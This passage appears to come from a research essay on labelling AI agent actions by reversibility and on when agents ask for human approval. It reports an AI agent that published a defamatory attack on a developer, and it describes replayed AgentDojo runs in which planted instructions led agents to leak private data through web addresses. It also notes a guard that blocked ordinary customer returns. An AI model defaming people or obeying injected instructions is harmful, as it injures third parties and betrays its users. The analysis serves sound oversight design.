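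The apology was easier to miss. Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* describes what appears to be the apology post as a programmer's story of coming to terms with matplotlib's design. A reader who saw only that entry wouldn't know that anyone had attacked Shambaugh or apologised to him.

The agent's anonymous operator also apologised, though conditionally: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator let the agent run for six days after the attack appeared.

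Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is only a rough guide to what readers believed, because commenters aren't a representative sample of them. Still, it suggests that how many people see a correction may matter as much as how it is worded.

Experiments on personal reputation suggest that a correction can repair most of the damage from a false claim when people do see it. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which a single false, negative claim badly damaged people's impression of someone. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none was detected in the other two. The combined evidence was inconclusive, so it doesn't establish that the damage disappears completely.

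Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the attack in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. The site pulled the article, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported. Shambaugh asked the site to give the specific reason for the retraction, because its vague wording had already led people to doubt the facts of the wider story.

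Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own version of events, which he thought had worked "for now". He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that there would be a public record. Deleting everything would have come closer to restoring the earlier state, but he would have lost the evidence of what had happened to him.

### Whether minds belong inside the boundary

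The argument for leaving out changes in what people believe and plan is that a label must separate some actions from others. A colleague who sees an agent rename a file will remember the old name for a while. If that memory counts, renaming a file is irreversible, and so is every other action that anyone notices. An operator who required approval for every irreversible action would be back to approving nearly every step. The problem is worse for descriptions that include the full history of the world, because under them no action is reversible.

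It is also hard to check whether a change in what people believe has been undone. An operator can compare a database before and after an attempted undo, but can't do the same with people's beliefs. Asking people what they believe would help only a little, because the question would remind them of the mistake.

On the other hand, much of what agents do is tell people things, and the benefits and harms depend on what those people then think and do. If only the stored text counts, the attack on Shambaugh was as reversible as a recipe on the same website. An agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions could then publish either one without asking.

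If the operator keeps a separate rating for severity, that rating would stop the attack even when judgments of reversibility exclude changes in people's minds. But whoever rates the severity has to estimate how long the damage will last and whether a correction would repair it, since a rumour that ends after ten minutes is less serious than one that still comes up in a person's job interviews. The rater therefore still has to judge whether changes in what people believe can be reversed.

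A rule could count some effects on minds and ignore the rest. Three such rules give different results:

| Effects that count | A colleague notices a renamed file | The agent wrongly calls off the meeting | The agent attacks Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effects | Ignored | Counted, because the email's purpose was to change plans | Depends on whose intention matters |
| Foreseeable effects | Counted, unless a mere memory is too slight | Counted | Counted |
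| Costly commitments | Ignored | Counted once somebody commits | Mostly ignored |

Intention is a poor test of whether an action can be reversed when nobody is sure who intended what. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. The attack would have the same words and the same readers in each case, so it would be odd if whether it can be undone depended on who intended it. The test also ignores accidental misunderstandings, however much damage they do.

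Foreseeability works better, and the *Restatement* uses it for promises. But it is too broad on its own, since anyone can foresee that people will remember what they see. The test has to be whether someone is likely to act on the belief or suffer from it. That excludes the renamed file and includes the meeting. It probably includes the attack too, because the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and respond as it liked, and its personality file contained the instruction "Don't stand down". A hostile post was foreseeable, although Shambaugh saw little reason to expect that it would spread so widely.

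Counting only costly commitments works best for the meeting, because the answer after ten minutes differs from the answer after somebody has rebooked. But it works poorly for reputation, because a reader who thinks less of Shambaugh has committed to nothing and might not make a costly decision until years later, when choosing whom to hire. Defamation law protects reputation itself, and in some cases courts presume damage without proof of a particular loss. An operator could follow that example by counting both foreseeable commitments and damaging claims about identifiable people.

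This combination excludes most ordinary messages and includes both of the harmful ones. But someone has to predict how readers will react, which is fairly easy for eight colleagues with a meeting on Thursday and much harder for a public post. When the audience is known, the operator can also have readers delay their commitments. If the agent asks people by email to keep their tickets until the organiser confirms the cancellation at noon, a correction sent at eleven will probably reach them before anyone has rebooked.

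## How well labels work in practice

Imperfect reversibility labels can still be useful, but an operator needs careful people to agree on most of them, and needs an agent that follows them to ask for approval at about the right times. Researchers have only begun to measure how often people agree on labels and how well agents time their requests.

### Rating the same tools twice

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, and Sufi alone later reviewed 150 of them. Sufi rated nine tools one at a time, with explanations, and approved an AI assistant's proposed ratings for another 139 in batches. Two tools stayed unrated because there was too little evidence about how they worked. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

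The reviewer's ratings matched the original labels 51% of the time. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which of two conflicting ratings is right, and it doesn't measure independent agreement, because the reviewer was a coauthor and AI had also helped to draft the original labels. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge these limits and say they haven't carried out the three-person agreement experiment they first proposed.

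*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, includes an agreement check of the missing kind, though on a different question. Two reviewers judged whether pairs of tool calls did materially the same thing. They agreed on 98.5% of the 197 pairs that neither marked as uncertain. That is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the pairs did match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

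κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, which was about 93% for these pairs. The result was κ = 0.792, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Waghmare and Sufi have no such figure for reversibility, but their results do show where the two sets of ratings differed:

| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
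|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools at the ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. Tools in the middle classes are rare, and the sample contained far more of them than a random sample would. If each class's match rate in the sample held across all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match.

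R1 did worst, with only one of 31 tools keeping its label. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether a rating should allow for possible failures. The first two assumptions concern the effect boundary and the principal rather than how the tools work.

R1 is also the only class that lets an agent change something without asking. If agents must ask from R2 upwards, then for 38 tools the second rating changed whether an agent had to ask, and 30 of those had first been rated R1. If Sufi's ratings are right, almost every tool that changes anything needs approval. The five classes would then work much like a simpler rule that lets agents read freely but requires them to ask before they write.

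### Hints and draft labels

Waghmare and Sufi also compared their draft labels with the hints that servers attach to their own tools. They found comparable hints for 481 tools. When they translated these hints into classes, the hints differed from the labels for 118 tools, about a quarter.

For 57 of those tools, the difference wouldn't matter to an agent that asks for approval at R2 and above, because both classes are below R2 or both are R2 or higher. Of the other 61, an agent following the hints would ask before using 41 that the draft labels let it use freely. It would freely use the remaining 20, which require approval under the draft labels. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint and an R4 label.

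An operator who switched from hints to labels would therefore require approval for 21 fewer tools. The drop in approval requests would depend on how often agents used each tool. The comparison also can't show whether the 20 tools are dangerous or the draft labels are too strict.

### Eight calls in a thousand

Labels would hardly matter if agents almost never did anything irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The calls were a random sample of 998,481 made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models.

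Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting them by hand. The post's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and its precise definitions are in an appendix.

By contrast, Waghmare and Sufi put 21% of their tools in R4. Both figures could be right, because Waghmare and Sufi counted tools while Anthropic counted calls, and an agent may read fifty files for each email it sends. Nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to jobs that involve many calls, such as repeated file edits.

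The share of irreversible calls also depends heavily on the effect boundary. Suppose that out of 1,000 calls, 600 read files, 380 edit files, 12 post updates to a company's internal chat and 8 email customers. If only messages to outsiders count as irreversible, the share is 0.8%. If messages to colleagues count too, because colleagues also remember what they read, it is 2%. If 100 of the edits overwrote text that nobody had saved, counting those edits too raises the share to 12%.

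Every call would count as irreversible if the label covered the time and computing it uses, since nobody can recover them. *Revisable by Design* leaves both out of its description of the agent's state because they have no bearing on whether to roll an action back.

Claude could consider the instructions and conversation before a tool call, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into a session. A call judged this way doesn't show whether a backup later worked, whether a colleague built on a change, or whether a customer acted on an email. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

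Judging calls separately can also hide how one step affects the next. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable flight to the wrong city, then a hotel and a car there that the user can cancel for free. Only one of the three calls is irreversible, but the user's trip is spoiled.

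Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they occurred at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as answering customers, so the true figure may be much lower. The share of irreversible calls also doesn't measure how much damage each one could do, and PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

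### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether their classes would make an agent ask for approval at the right times. They took 2,158 recorded agent runs and worked out where different approval rules would have paused them. Some runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can hijack it, and the rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by 2026 standards.

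The attacker achieved their goal in 47 runs. Waghmare and Sufi could link the attack to a particular action in 29 of them, and they checked whether each rule would have required a person's approval before that action. They also counted approval requests in 1,209 runs with no attack. The agent completed its task in 770 of these, and the last column shows how many of the 770 would have needed no approval.

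| Rule | Attack actions covered, out of 29 | Requests in ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before any write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility classes, web reading treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |
| Reversibility classes, web reading treated as possible disclosure | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

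The last row shows the version Waghmare and Sufi built. It covers 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and makes nine more requests, but all 11 depend on how the read/write rule treats web reading. When an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can trick it into putting private text in that address. The read/write rule allows this because nothing has been written. Their guard asks before opening a page once the agent has read data, because this test had no approved sites.

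Treating web reading as possible disclosure is a good idea, but an operator could add it to the read/write rule without using five classes. Without that assumption, the classes covered the same number of attack actions as the read/write rule and led to only four fewer requests across 1,209 runs. In the customer service runs, the guard and the read/write rule produced the same number of requests in every run. Sufi's ratings would suggest this result, since a scheme with few usable R1 labels can rarely let an agent write without asking.

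The increase in requests was small on average but large in one setting. All 11 extra cases came from a simulated workspace in Slack, a chat service for companies. In ordinary Slack runs, requests rose from 34 to 47, or by 38%. An operator whose agents mostly work in such a setting should expect an increase closer to 38% than to the overall 0.5%.

Waghmare and Sufi only worked out where a rule would have required a person's approval, so the replay can't show whether that person would have refused the attacker's action or approved it without much thought. A refusal might also have changed everything the agent did next.

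### A score for each action

The system in *POLAR* calculates a score before each call that would change something. Somebody first has to write down how the effects of each tool could be undone, using five tiers:

| Tier | Way back | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* |
| T2 | The action can reverse its own effect if a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
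| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action, with a loss such as a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | None, because the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5 | None, because the action has an outside effect, such as an email | 0 |

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, expresses the writer's confidence in the entry. People set both the weights and the losses by hand. Before each call, the program rebuilds the current state from the database and looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the agent's changes. The score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

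φ(π) = min φ(*u*), for every step *u* in π

The program blocks the call if it finds no sequence of undo steps or if the sequence scores below 0.80. An undo with one step at 0.99 and another at 0.855 scores 0.855, so the call goes ahead. Adding a step that scores 0 blocks the call.

Taking the minimum makes sense when one failed step ruins the whole recovery, but it ignores losses that add up. Ten cancellations that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together, even though the user pays ten fees. The program uses the total loss only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

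This is a conditional label with a score attached, and the score can look more objective than it is. The 979 recovery plans the program approved had only four scores, which came from the tiers and the hand-set weights. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would have rejected about a third of those plans, all of them compensations. The program also never tries out a recovery sequence, so a plan with a perfect score might still fail.

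The researchers tested the system with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The average reward, a score for completing the task, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models in the airline setting, but for only one in retail. The average reward for gpt-oss-120B in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

The system often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because it classed them as having outside effects, which may explain the retail results. An irreversible action isn't necessarily one that anybody wants to reverse, and customers commonly want to return or exchange things. An agent that refuses can't complete the task.

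It is also unclear how much the search for ways to undo actions contributed to the airline gains. A separate test with one model allowed only T1 entries. The airline setting has none, so the program blocked nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better just because something stops it from changing bookings.

Reward doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody independently judged which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have been harmful, so the results can't show how often the system prevented damage and how often it hindered a customer. The system can also ask the user to confirm a call instead of blocking it, which might suit retail better, but *POLAR* gives no comparison for that mode because the saved results were inconsistent.

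### The cost of each mistake

A label can be too strict or too lenient. Counting such mistakes isn't enough to compare them, because their costs vary so much. As a rough guide, an agent should ask when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *q* is the chance that a person notices the mistake when asked, *L* is the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of asking.

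Suppose *p* is 1%, *q* is 80% and asking takes 50 cents' worth of somebody's time. Asking about a $28 shirt that nobody can return saves about 22 cents on average, which is less than asking costs. Asking about a $2,000 non-refundable flight saves $16, so failing to ask about it costs as much as 32 needless requests. So the 41 tools whose hints were stricter than the draft labels don't simply cancel out the 20 whose hints were more lenient.

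Reversibility matters here because it affects *L*. If the action can be undone, *L* is the cost of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime, such as the missed rent. A label gives only part of *L* to an operator, who has to estimate the rest.

Needless requests also lower *q*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. If a tired user notices only one mistake in five, asking about the flight is worth $4 instead of $16. Some users stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users had chosen a mode that allows everything to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

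Uninformative requests were a factor in 31 of the reports. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do.

Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be watching what it does. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise file edits that somebody can revert, but it works badly for emails, which have already been sent by the time the user sees them.

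Cutting the number of approval requests is therefore not enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) modelled sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the user more likely to approve the next one. Fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The strength of this fatigue was an assumption, and changing it changed which approval rule did best.

### Alternatives to a bare label

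Permission requests are more useful when they include the recovery conditions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether an action is recoverable. The label "R2" means little to most people, but they can act on "the shop will cancel free of charge until it ships the parcel, usually within two hours". A specific statement can also be tested and corrected, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi found that a soft reset didn't fully undo a merge.

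Such statements take work to write and can go out of date when a supplier changes a command, as Railway did. A program can check some conditions at the moment of the call. Cursor lets its automated reviewer open files in the user's workspace before deciding, because a command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents.

When the cost of recovery is known, the user could approve a budget in advance instead of approving each action. With a budget of $20 a week, an agent could make a hotel booking that costs $15 to cancel, but would have to ask before making a second. The program should deduct the $15 when the agent books, not when somebody cancels. Otherwise the agent could make ten bookings before anyone noticed, and cancelling them would cost $150. Waghmare and Sufi's replay assumed no budget, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,904 requests a budget would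 have avoided. A budget is little use for disclosures, since few people could put a price on a leaked diagnosis.

A successful test of the undo is better evidence that an action is reversible than a label or a written condition. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of a file, configuration or database before any action it classes as destructive or irreversible. If the operator has also restored such a copy on a spare machine, and checked that this keeps changes made after the copy was saved, there is a good case for letting the agent edit without asking.

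Waghmare and Sufi's replay suggests that saved copies may spare people few requests. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for a private copy, and all 15 files could be restored exactly in simulation. Fourteen of these additions came from runs with planted instructions and only one from an ordinary run, so the copies would have spared a legitimate user a single request. The benchmarks contain little file editing, though, and copies might spare far more requests for a programmer whose agent edits files all day.

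Saved copies can't recall an email or a published message, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible external actions of that kind.
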